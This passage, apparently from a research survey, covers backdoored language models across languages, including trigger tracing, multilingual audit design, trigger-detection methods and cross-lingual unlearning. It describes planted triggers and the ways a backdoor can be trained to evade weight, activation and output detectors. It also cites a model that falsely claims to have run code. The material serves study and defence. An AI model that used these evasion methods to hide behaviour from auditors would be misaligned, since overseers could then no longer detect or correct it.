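A planted trigger might work through activity that no existing direction describes. The Gaperon models have one trigger that switches the output to French and another that switches it to German. These triggers are useful for studying this possibility because researchers know the exact words and can easily measure the effect.

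In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. They replaced each head's output for a fake Latin phrase with its average output for the real trigger. They then repeated this without any trigger, using the head's average output for French or German text. They identified the top ten heads for the trigger and the top ten for natural language.

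The overlap between the two lists, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one), was between 0.18 and 0.43 across three model sizes and two languages. For lists of ten, that means three to six heads in common. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01. The trigger therefore works partly through heads that normally set the output language, although at least four of the ten trigger heads were not on the other list.

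Switching off the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the model to predict, but it had no significant effect for French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that the models produce French by default because so much of Gaperon's training text was French.

Kulumba and colleagues studied the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model by training a probe at each layer, a simple classifier that uses the hidden state to distinguish French text from English. When English text ended with the trigger, the probes detected almost no sign of French in layers 17 to 26 (the last layer is 31). The estimated probability of French rose to nearly 1 only at the very end. Yet corrupting the last token's hidden state at any layer stopped the switch to French, so that state carried information needed for the switch at every layer.

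In both studies, the model assembles the trigger in its early layers and uses its ordinary language components in its late ones. Three of the prominent shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes detected nothing. The trigger's signal may therefore stay separate from the usual signs of French in the middle layers and join them near the output.

The two studies disagree about which late components produce the effect. Lasnier and colleagues point to heads in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 62% of the effect to the feed-forward part of the last layer and about 22% to attention in layer 17, with no other large contribution after the early layers. The disagreement may come from their different methods. Lasnier and colleagues compared the real trigger with fake Latin phrases and measured the probability of the right next token.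 Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise and compared the scores of typical French and English tokens.

Lasnier and colleagues argue that a search for abnormal activity can miss the trigger, because the trigger works through normal components. Kulumba and colleagues argue that a search for language-like signals in the middle layers would miss it entirely. Both warnings can be right, because they concern different layers. A monitor on the shared late heads might work, but by that stage the model is about to write a French word, which anyone can see in the output.

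However, the probes' failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. They learned to recognise the language of the text the model was reading, from only 30 pairs of sentences. In the trigger test that text was English followed by some Latin, so "not French" was a reasonable answer. A detector would need to predict the language of the next word, and researchers could train one on English prompts that openly ask for an answer in French. Kulumba and colleagues also describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the natural direction for French, but they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in most of the layers concerned. They have shown only that one kind of probe misses the signal, and other simple probes might still detect it.

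A filter that looks for the exact phrase could also miss reordered versions of the trigger. The three-word trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. In the fifth, a complete reversal, it worked 69.8% of the time.

### An attempt to trace "cf"

Beniwal and colleagues tried to trace their own trigger, "cf", through Gemma with an existing tool that draws the main routes by which information flows between tokens. In one example, they gave a model poisoned in Spanish a German sentence containing "cf", and none of the routes in the diagram passed through the trigger. They also examined a Hindi sentence and an English-only case, and concluded that current tools can't trace the backdoor.

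The Spanish backdoor worked on every German test sentence at the middle dose of poison, so information about "cf" must reach the answer, even though the diagram doesn't show how. A method that shows only the largest contributions can miss an effect that is spread over many small ones. The effect was spread this way in Gaperon, where no attention head in the early layers supplied more than about 3% of it.

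A few diagrams are also weak evidence about detection in general. Activation patching, which both Gaperon teams used, would be a better test. One could replace the hidden states for "cf" with those for another rare word, one layer at a time, and record at which layers this makes the toxic label disappear. Doing this with German and Hindi sentences would show whether the backdoor depends on the same layers in both languages.

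### Broad dispositions and unknown triggers

In all these tracing experiments, the researchers already knew the trigger. An auditor usually doesn't, and without the trigger there may be no unusual activity to find in any language.

Suppose a misaligned model gives harmful answers to 20% of ordinary questions. Twenty answers would include at least one harmful answer about 99% of the time. Now suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase that occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. Even with a perfect detector, 10,000 prompts would reveal it only about 1% of the time, and translating them into twelve languages would help little, because the translations wouldn't contain the phrase either. (Comparing the model's weights before and after tuning avoids this difficulty, since the change is there whether or not anyone uses the trigger.)

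Shared representations should help most with detecting broad dispositions, such as weakened refusals or a more harmful character, because these affect ordinary prompts and the directions found for them in English keep at least some of their effect in many other languages. A detector based on these directions still needs its threshold set separately for each language, and its results are less trustworthy in low-resource languages. It may also miss a disposition that came from different training data, since misalignment directions can differ between datasets even within English.

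When the trigger is unknown, a monitor that runs while people use the model is more likely to detect the backdoor than a test beforehand, because it is running when someone enters the trigger. Researchers can compute a direction in advance for a refusal or a switch to a malicious character, so a monitor might recognise these behaviours without recognising the trigger. They can't do this for a favourable mention of an airline or a wrong toxicity label unless they have already thought to look for that behaviour.

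## How to test a model for hidden behaviours in several languages

The simplest audit is to send a model many prompts in several languages and check the answers. This can catch behaviours that appear fairly often on ordinary prompts, if the auditor picks the right languages and can tell a refusal from a failure to understand. Finding a backdoor with an unknown trigger requires other methods.

### How many prompts an audit needs

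Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of ordinary prompts. The chance that n independent prompts all miss the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an auditor needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Rate of the behaviour | Prompts in one language | Prompts in twelve languages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 348 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 |

The last column allows for a behaviour that appears in only one of the twelve languages. If a 1% behaviour were equally common in all of them, 25 prompts per language would be enough, because it could be detected in any language. But if it appeared in only one language, the chance of detecting it with 25 prompts per language would be only 22%.

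The formula also requires independent prompts, and translations of the same question are not independent. Misalignment rates vary so much between questions that asking 299 different questions is a much better test than asking the eight standard ones 37 times each.

Seeing a behaviour once proves little if the original model also showed it occasionally. In the earlier invented example, where Thai refusals rose from 10% to 12%, the auditor would need about 3,800 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (at the usual 5% level). Giving both models the same prompts lowers this number, because some prompts are more likely than others to get a refusal from either model.

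For a backdoor, p can't exceed the share of test prompts that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody writes by accident, that share is practically zero. Guessing the phrase is hopeless too. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length.

Triggers that are topics or names are easier to find. The backdoor that made GPT-4o refuse requests about sport would show up in any test set with a few sports questions. An audit should therefore cover many subjects, well-known people and types of task, even if this leaves fewer prompts for each.

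### Which languages to test

A trained behaviour is usually strongest in the language of its training data, so the audit should start there. If a company bought data from several suppliers, it should test every language in which any supplier provided answers. The audit should also include English, whatever the training language, because tuning on harmless Portuguese or Hindi data weakened some small models' refusals in English.

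The next languages to test are those that the model represents in a similar way. An auditor who can read the hidden states could find these by comparing the states for a few hundred translated sentences. Relying on language families is riskier, because Gemma's Italian "cf" backdoor worked far better in English than in Spanish. Similarity inside the model is also an imperfect guide, so it makes sense to add a few languages chosen at random.

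Low-resource languages need testing because models already refuse less reliably in them and developers are probably less likely to have checked them. The audit should also include prompts that mix languages, because many multilingual people write this way and only a particular mixture triggered the *CL-Attack* backdoor.

The parts of a task can also be in different languages. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests, each with a web address, and a tool for fetching the page. The models fetched the page for 46.9% of English requests and for 67.4% of requests in six other languages. Translating only the page did not consistently increase harmful answers. But when four commercial models had to answer in the page's language instead of English, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3%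 to 57.4%.

These figures show that an audit should vary the language of the request, the source material and the answer separately. It should also record which tools the model uses, because a change in tool use may not be visible in the final answer. The figures don't measure cross-language transfer, because these models had no planted behaviour.

### What an English-only audit misses

Suppose a company tunes an assistant on Portuguese data. The table lists five faults that tuning might introduce. The middle columns show how often each fault appears on suitable prompts that contain no secret phrase. The last two columns show the chance of seeing the fault at least once.

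| Fault | English | Portuguese | Hindi | Yoruba | 300 English prompts | 75 prompts in each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusals everywhere | 20% | 25% | 18% | 15% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Harmful advice that spreads weakly | 0.3% | 12% | 1% | 0.1% | 59% | over 99% |
| Harmful advice in Portuguese only | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | over 99% |
| Failed refusals in Yoruba only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% | over 99% |
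| Refusal after a secret phrase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The English-only audit reliably catches only the first fault. An audit that spreads the same number of prompts over four languages catches every fault except the backdoor. The fault in the third row could come from a backdoor triggered by Portuguese or from one bad supplier, and the four-language audit would catch it in either case.

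Spreading a fixed number of prompts across languages makes it easier to miss a fault that appears in only one of them. If a fault appeared on 1% of English prompts and nowhere else, 300 English prompts would catch it 95% of the time and 75 would catch it 53% of the time. An auditor who can send only a limited number of prompts could start with a small sample in every language, then send more in any language that produced a suspicious answer.

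### Errors in translation and judging

Most multilingual tests use translations of English prompts, and a bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless or meaningless one. Nawal and colleagues had two models judge whether their translated requests kept the original meaning, and between 86.5% and 100% did, depending on the language and the judge. Keeping only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check reduced the rise in page fetching from 27.5 to 23.3 percentage points, so poor translations don't explain most of the effect. However, the researchers couldn't find suitable native speakers to check the requests.

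Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, used a more thorough procedure. Five models translated each prompt, two of them translated the results back into English to check for changes in meaning, and native or proficient speakers chose the final version. Human review matters because a model translating an odd sentence back into English may restore the intended meaning, which hides the error.

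Prompts written for the local culture are a useful addition to translated ones, but can't simply replace them. Oppong and colleagues found that literal translations sometimes preserved the intent of a request better than culturally adapted versions.

The model that judges the answers may also be less accurate in some languages. Nawal and colleagues asked one native speaker each of English, Chinese and Hindi to rate 400 answers for harm on a five-point scale. The judge, GPT-4o, matched the native speaker's rating exactly 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. No native speaker checked the ratings in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, where errors are probably more common.

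Missed cases make an audit less sensitive. If a judge recognises only 70% of harmful answers in Hausa, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers will seem to occur in 0.7%, and the auditor will need 427 prompts instead of 299. False alarms can be worse. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will produce about six false alarms in 299 prompts, while a 1% behaviour will produce only about three real cases.

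A native speaker should therefore read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others. A cheaper check is to translate the answers into English and judge them again. When Nawal and colleagues did this with the answers in the page's language, the share judged harmful changed from 57.4% to 56.3%, so their conclusion held.

### Failure to understand can look like safety

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request rarely gives a harmful answer. The untuned Tiny Aya, for example, would have scored 96% safe on the mixed-language requests described earlier, although it refused only 66% of them. These figures come from a preliminary Cohere Labs community report that doesn't give the number of prompts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The volunteers argue that as models improve, confused answers like Tiny Aya's will become either refusals or compliance, but they say they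 can't yet predict which.

Nawal and colleagues found the same problem in four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. When asked for English summaries of harmful requests, the models identified the goal of 99.2% of the requests written in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those written in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

The researchers also had a model sort the answers that the judge had labelled harmless, and no person checked the sorting. When the small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of these answers were genuine refusals, while 51.5% blamed the language or were unusable. The 51.5% drops to 34.5% if vague answers don't count as failures. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were genuine refusals and 79.2% blamed the language or were unusable. In the six larger or commercial models, at least 70% of the harmless answers were refusals in each language, so the problem seems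 much smaller in models that know the languages better.

If a model doesn't understand some languages well, the ranking of languages by how often it gives unsafe answers can reverse. Malik and colleagues tested PALO, an image and text model that had learned most of its languages from translated examples late in training. It gave unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests in Urdu and 6% in Bengali, far fewer than in English, but it also rarely refused requests in Urdu or Bengali. Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data throughout its training, gave unsafe answers to 3% of requests in English, 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali.

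Malik and colleagues call PALO's pattern "safety-by-failure" and conclude that Qwen3-VL's safety is genuine. The first claim is better supported than the second. When the harmful text was inside an image, Qwen3-VL refused 4% to 21% of the time and gave unsafe answers 5% to 16% of the time. At least 63% of its answers were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe, and the refusal rate doesn't show whether it understood those requests.

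An audit for a planted refusal can produce the opposite error. If a model says it can't help because it doesn't know Yoruba, a careless judge might count this as a sign of the backdoor.

A better audit would sort answers into refusals, harmful answers, useful harmless answers and failures, and report all four. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, separates refusals and harmful answers from "deflected" ones, which are off-target or incoherent. It also includes harmless prompts, which are a useful control because they show how often a model fails when it has no reason to refuse. These prompts produced more deflected answers in African languages than in English.

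The auditor can also ask the model to summarise each request and calculate a separate rate of harmful answers for the requests it understood. When Nawal and colleagues did this for the small models, leaving out requests for copyrighted text, the harmful share of answers to understood requests was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the four low-resource languages. For requests the models failed to understand in those languages, the harmful share fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. The overall rate alone would have made the low-resource languages seem safer.

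### Comparing the model with its original

An auditor who has the model's weights can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. There seems to be no published test of whether any method for doing this finds a backdoor that crosses languages.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Other inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Weights | The original model, and for one version several clean fine-tunes of it | Ranked words |
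| Comparing activations or outputs | Hidden states or next-token scores | The original model and ordinary text | Ranked words |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Hidden states | A clean public model, about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a set of test prompts | Ranked prompts |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Permission to train part of the model | 200 to 450 examples of a suspected behaviour, and a control | How readily the model learns the behaviour |

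Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the difference between the weights, ΔW. It takes the representation x_k of each token k as it enters an early layer of the original model, and measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed that layer's response to it:

score(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in clean fine-tunes. If a token scores 5, and its scores in clean fine-tunes have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is four standard deviations above that average. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, "ledger" ranked first in the whole vocabulary. The method ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the suspect models. But an attacker who knew the formula could train the model to keep the trigger's score low, which defeated the method for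 both backdoors tested without weakening the attack.

This approach should suit multilingual audits because ΔW is the same whichever language a user writes in. If the method recovers a French trigger, the auditor can translate it and test the translations. But the published version of the method discards candidates shorter than three characters, which would exclude many Chinese words.

Other methods look for the behaviour instead of the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several of them on backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one in which a code in the prompt makes the model bring up whales. The weight method finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what the layers write into the hidden state, and converts them into words. The activation method takes the average difference in hidden states between the two models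 on ordinary text, and converts that into words. The output method lists the words that the tuned model favours more than the original does.

The researchers also built versions of the backdoor designed to avoid detection. This table shows the highest rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 candidates, using the best version of each method:

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
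|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled, same behaviour | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the hidden state trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No single method withstood every evasion, so an auditor should compare weights and either activations or outputs. Real audits will be harder than this test, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for and backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For one backdoor that removed refusals, refusal words ranked just as highly for the control, so the method had detected a change in refusals but not the backdoor.

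The rankings include only words in Latin script, so a behaviour expressed in Hindi or Thai would not appear. In a search for the trigger "BadMagic", the top ten candidates included "magique" and "magia", the French and Italian words for magic. This could reflect a link between languages or just the words' similar spelling to the English "magic".

An auditor could easily adapt the activation and output methods by running them on ordinary text in each language. A behaviour trained in Portuguese might leave a clearer trace on Portuguese text than on English text, but nobody seems to have tested this.

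### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning works even if the auditor doesn't have the exact original model. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on ordinary prompts, which almost never contain the trigger. The clean model therefore learns the suspect model's normal activity but not the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of test prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' hidden states still differ.

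In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter don't trigger the backdoor but still scored about six standard deviations above the average, so an auditor could find the subject without guessing the trigger. Across eight backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters, prompts with the real trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average. The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

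If the ordinary prompts used in this method are all in English, the clean model never learns to match the suspect in Thai, and every Thai prompt may look suspicious. Adding ordinary Thai prompts should fix this unless Thai itself is the trigger. In that case, those prompts will set off the hidden behaviour during matching, and the clean model may learn it too. Testers could instead match only on English, then repeat the procedure with a model known to be clean in place of the suspect, to see how large the differences in Thai normally are.

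### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has that behaviour in some hidden form. They train a small random share of the model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour. They then compare how strongly the behaviour appears with how strongly it appears when they train all the parameters:

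recovered share = score after training some parameters / score after training all parameters

The auditor repeats this with a model that lacks the behaviour, or with a behaviour the suspect model is not thought to have. In Qwen3.6-35B, training 5% of the adapter's parameters gave a recovered share of 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, which the model was already known to do on certain prompts. The share was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. The method also distinguished five models with planted behaviours from their clean controls, which ten kinds of misleading prompt had failed to do.

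The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour and write examples of it, and the method doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. Their study involves another language only in a control, where Gemma learned to answer English questions in Greek. That took at least 25% of the adapter's parameters, more than Gemma needed to learn to express distress, which it already tends to do in long conversations.

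An auditor may be able to use English examples to detect a behaviour that appears only in Portuguese. If the model represents the behaviour similarly in both languages, it should learn the English version unusually quickly, and the auditor wouldn't need to know which language to suspect. To test this, researchers could train one model to insult only people who write in Portuguese, and a control model on the same Portuguese prompts with polite answers. They could then compare how quickly the two models learn to insult people in each language. If the English insults distinguished the models about as well as the Portuguese ones did, one set of English examples could cover many languages.

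## Whether removing a behaviour in one language removes it in the others

A developer who finds a hidden behaviour in an audit will want to train it away, and doing so in only one language takes the least work. Unlearning in one language usually has some effect in others, but the effect ranges from a few percentage points to almost complete forgetting. Most of the evidence is about unlearning facts rather than behaviours, because researchers have studied unlearning mainly as a way to delete private or copyrighted information.

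### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on two datasets. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains similar material that it should keep.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making the answers in the forget set less probable. It has no built-in stopping point, so it can continue until the model no longer produces sensible text. Gradient difference limits this damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set.

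Preference-style losses are usually gentler. For unlearning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats the answer to be forgotten as the worse one and some version of "I don't know" as the better one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) needs only the worse answer. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in a reference model, and β is a constant, NPO minimises:

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

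This pushes down the answer's log-probability with a strength of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, the strength falls from 1 at r = 1 to about 0.02 at r = 0.01, so the method pushes much less once the answer has become unlikely, while gradient ascent keeps pushing.

A third approach edits the weights directly. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, describe their own method, UNLEARN, which trains a thin matrix in each layer on the target facts to find the weight change T that encodes them. It then takes out of T whatever overlaps with related tasks, which leaves T′, and subtracts a mixture of the two from the weights:

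W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

If T were (3, 4) and the related tasks lay along (1, 0), T′ would be (0, 4). Raising α towards 1 protects related knowledge, and lowering it makes the forgetting stronger.

### How researchers score forgetting

Many of these studies use TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget two or 20 of them (1% or 10%).

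TOFU's own test compares the unlearned model with a model trained only on the authors to be kept. The "truth ratio" for each question is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a correct one, adjusted for length. A statistical test gives a p-value for the hypothesis that both models' ratios come from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.1 counts as successful forgetting.

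*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes this as a comparison with the original model, but that can't be right, because a model that had forgotten nothing would then pass.

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference between the model and one that never learned the facts, which is more likely when there are few questions. A low p-value doesn't prove that the facts are still there. Gradient ascent left Llama 3 with a general ability score of zero, so it could hardly answer anything. Its p-value was still about 10⁻²², because a broken model also behaves differently from one that never learned the facts.

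### How far taught facts spread

Before asking whether forgetting spreads, it helps to know how far the facts themselves spread. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on TOFU in one language and asked the questions in five. Another model checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and people agreed with its judgements 89% of the time. Here are the scores, out of 100, for facts taught only in English:

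| Model | English | German | Russian | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 11 | 15 | 10 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 | 86 | 47 | 31 | 12 |

Gemma could give most of the facts in German, while Qwen could give few of them in any other language. The Gemma figures come from a single run, and the questions are about two authors, so small differences mean little. The scores also aren't adjusted for what the models would have guessed correctly before fine-tuning, and the lowest ones may be mostly guesses. Spread also depended on direction. Gemma scored 53 in English on facts taught in German, compared with 86 in German on facts taught in English.

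These scores understate what Qwen had learned. When the researchers asked the English-taught model questions in German but told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points, compared with 27 to 30 points for questions in the other three languages. The model could evidently connect a German question to a fact it had learned in English, but often couldn't express the answer in German. For the same reason, a hidden behaviour could be present but hard to see in the language being tested.

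### Unlearning in one language at a time

The clearest test of forgetting used a version of Qwen that had learned the facts in all five languages and started with scores of 92 to 100. Xiang and colleagues made it forget two authors in one language with DPO, and repeated this with five different choices of authors. The table shows how many points the score fell:

| Unlearned in | English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
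|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 | 45 | 49 | 19 | 8 |
| German | 39 | 84 | 28 | 21 | 8 |
| Turkish | 32 | 30 | 87 | 11 | 5 |
| Russian | 13 | 13 | 11 | 85 | 7 |
| Chinese | 11 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 90 |

The average fall was 87 points in the language used for unlearning and 20 points in the other languages. A developer who did the unlearning and testing only in English would see a near-perfect result, even though the model still answered almost all the questions in Chinese.

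Unlearning spread most among English, German and Turkish, which share the Latin script. Xiang and colleagues conclude that it spreads best between languages that share both script and ancestry. But unlearning in English affected Turkish, which is unrelated to English, at least as much as it affected German, which is related. Script seems to matter more than ancestry here, though many of these figures have a margin of error of around 10 points.

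Forgetting can also spread from a language in which the model answers badly. A version of Qwen that had learned the facts only in Turkish scored 11 in English, but unlearning in English still cut its Turkish score by 55 points. This makes sense if English questions produce hidden states similar to those for Turkish questions, even when the model can't turn those states into a correct English answer.

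How much unlearning in one language affects another also depends on the method. For a Gemma model taught in Turkish, unlearning in Russian lowered the Turkish score by 4 points with DPO, 12 with NPO and 64 with gradient ascent. Each result comes from a single run, but the order fits the formulas above. Gradient ascent keeps changing the weights after the Russian answers have become unlikely, and stronger training should spread a change further to other languages.

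### Unlearning in several languages together

Unlearning in several languages at once can affect the remaining languages much more than unlearning in just one. When Xiang and colleagues made Qwen unlearn a set of facts in English, German and Russian together, its Chinese score fell by 68 points. Unlearning in any one of the three had lowered it by only 7 or 8 points.

This resembles the jump in BLOOM when an attacker poisoned two languages instead of one, and the shared meaning of the examples may again be the reason. But three languages also supply three times as many training examples, and the researchers didn't separate the two effects. The jump also appeared only for Chinese in Qwen. Unlearning in English, Chinese and Russian together lowered the Turkish score by 75 points, about the sum of the separate effects (73). In a single Gemma run, unlearning in English, German and Russian together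 lowered the Chinese score by 34 points, not far above the sum of 26.

Lizzo and Heck found the same general pattern with UNLEARN. For every language they left out, unlearning in all the others worked better in that language than unlearning in just one of them. A developer who wants to remove something in every language should therefore unlearn it in several, including some with different scripts.

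### Script and shared weights

Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They tested seven methods of making Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 forget 20 authors. When unlearning was done in English and tested in Spanish, only UNLEARN passed TOFU's criterion. The other six had p-values below 10⁻¹¹ in Llama 3.

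The six methods that failed the criterion in Spanish had also failed it in English, so their results are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that most methods fail to carry forgetting into other languages. An independent test of UNLEARN would be useful, because its inventors ran this comparison and report two different p-values for the same Mixtral test (0.241 and 0.177, both passes).

Here are the p-values for UNLEARN in Llama 3, where anything above 0.1 is a pass:

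| Unlearned in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | 0.0001 | 0.035 |
| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.154 | 0.090 |

The two Hindi columns are the best evidence that script matters, because the language stays the same. After unlearning in English, the model passed in Hindi written in Latin letters and failed in the usual Devanagari script. Aya 23 had the same pattern in Hindi and Chinese. Mixtral's Chinese results are hard to interpret because its general ability score in Chinese was only 0.05 before unlearning.

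Lizzo and Heck argue that a failure in Hindi shows that the information is still accessible there. Damage to the model's Hindi could also explain the low p-value, since unlearning in English lowered Llama 3's general ability score from 0.41 to 0.28 in Hindi but only from 0.62 to 0.60 in English. Reading the model's answers would show whether it still knew the facts.

The researchers also divided the weight changes for the facts into a part shared by all the languages and a part specific to each one. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language while keeping most of its general ability. Removing one language's own part caused forgetting mainly in that language. If this works for behaviours, a developer could choose whether to remove a behaviour in one language or in all of them. The newer models, Llama 4 and Magistral, generally forgot more across languages than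 Llama 3 and Mixtral.

### Forgetting that damages other knowledge

Forgetting can also spread to facts that the model should keep. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about recent events in ten languages and paired each fact to forget with a similar one to keep. For example, a fact about Hurricane Helene might have a counterpart about Hurricane Milton. They then unlearned the first group in one language at a time. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the right answer, in per cent, averaged over all ten choices of language:

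| Model | Forget: same language | Forget: other languages | Keep: same language | Keep: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Never taught the facts to forget | 7 | 7 | 70 | 70 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| NPO | 1 | 3 | 68 | 28 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 3 | 7 | 73 | 32 |

After unlearning in one language, no method's average score in the other languages is above 7%, which is what a model that never learned the facts gets. On average, then, the forgetting in those languages went far enough, although Shao and colleagues describe it as incomplete because the scores are higher than in the language of unlearning.

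Unlearning can still transfer very poorly between some pairs of languages. The model's word-overlap score averaged 0.77 before unlearning. With gradient difference, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left only 0.01 in Bengali.

The damage to facts that the model should have kept is a bigger problem. After unlearning with NPO, the model retained these facts almost perfectly in the language of unlearning but lost more than half of them in the other nine languages, probably because the retain set didn't cover those languages. A developer who tested only in the language of unlearning would miss the damage. Adding retain examples in other languages is an obvious remedy, and Shao and colleagues' benchmark would be a good way to test it.

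A general test can miss this damage too. In another experiment, the aim was to make a model forget facts in one language but keep them in the others. After gradient ascent, accuracy on a multilingual reading test was 79%, close to the original 81%, but in the language of unlearning, the rate of exact answers about facts the model was meant to keep fell from 79% to 3%. None of the six methods confined the forgetting to one language. The rate of exact answers in the other languages fell to 12% or less, when it should have stayed near 76%.

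### Facts and stereotypes in Aya

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, conclude instead that unlearning a fact in one language mostly doesn't remove it from the others. They trained Aya-Expanse-8B on the TOFU dataset in ten languages, then made it forget two of the dataset's fictional authors in one language at a time.

Their measure makes some large changes look small. It divides the correct answer's average probability per token after unlearning by the same figure before unlearning. After unlearning in English, this ratio was 0.38 in Russian, which the researchers call moderate. If every token in a 20-token answer became 0.38 times as likely, the whole answer would become 0.38²⁰ times as likely, or about four billionths. Unlearning in Russian had a stronger effect on English, with a ratio of 0.20. These ratios don't show whether the model still gives the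 right answer. In one example, after unlearning in English, the model still correctly named an invented author's prize when asked in French.

Shao and colleagues found that forgetting spread widely, and the disagreement may be partly because they used a much larger set of facts. More facts mean more training, which should spread the change further. The models, methods and measures also differ, so this is only one possibility.

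Forgetting in Aya spread somewhat further between languages with similar grammar. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method, so grammatical similarity accounts for only about 12% to 16% of the variation.

Farashah and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to removing a behaviour. They turned a collection of national stereotypes into multiple-choice questions, such as which nationality a "wealthy" person has, and included "Unknown" as an option. They trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" instead of the stereotyped answer. Stereotyped answers became much rarer in all ten languages.

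This suggests that a general tendency is easier to remove across languages than a particular fact. The model can answer every question about stereotypes by following one rule, to choose "Unknown", whereas each fact about an author has to be removed separately. But the model may have learned this rule without losing the stereotypes. The researchers noticed that it also tended to give neutral answers to unrelated questions, and added a penalty to prevent this. Testing it in all ten languages on questions that have a clear right answer and an "Unknown" option would show whether it still chooses "Unknown" when it shouldn't.

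### Suppression and removal

When a model no longer gives an answer, the information may be gone, or it may still be in the model but suppressed. The evidence mostly points to suppression.

Xiang and colleagues compared Qwen's hidden states for the same questions before and after unlearning. The states stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late, more language-specific ones. This evidence is only suggestive. Even unrelated questions had very similar hidden states by this measure, so it could miss a small but important change.

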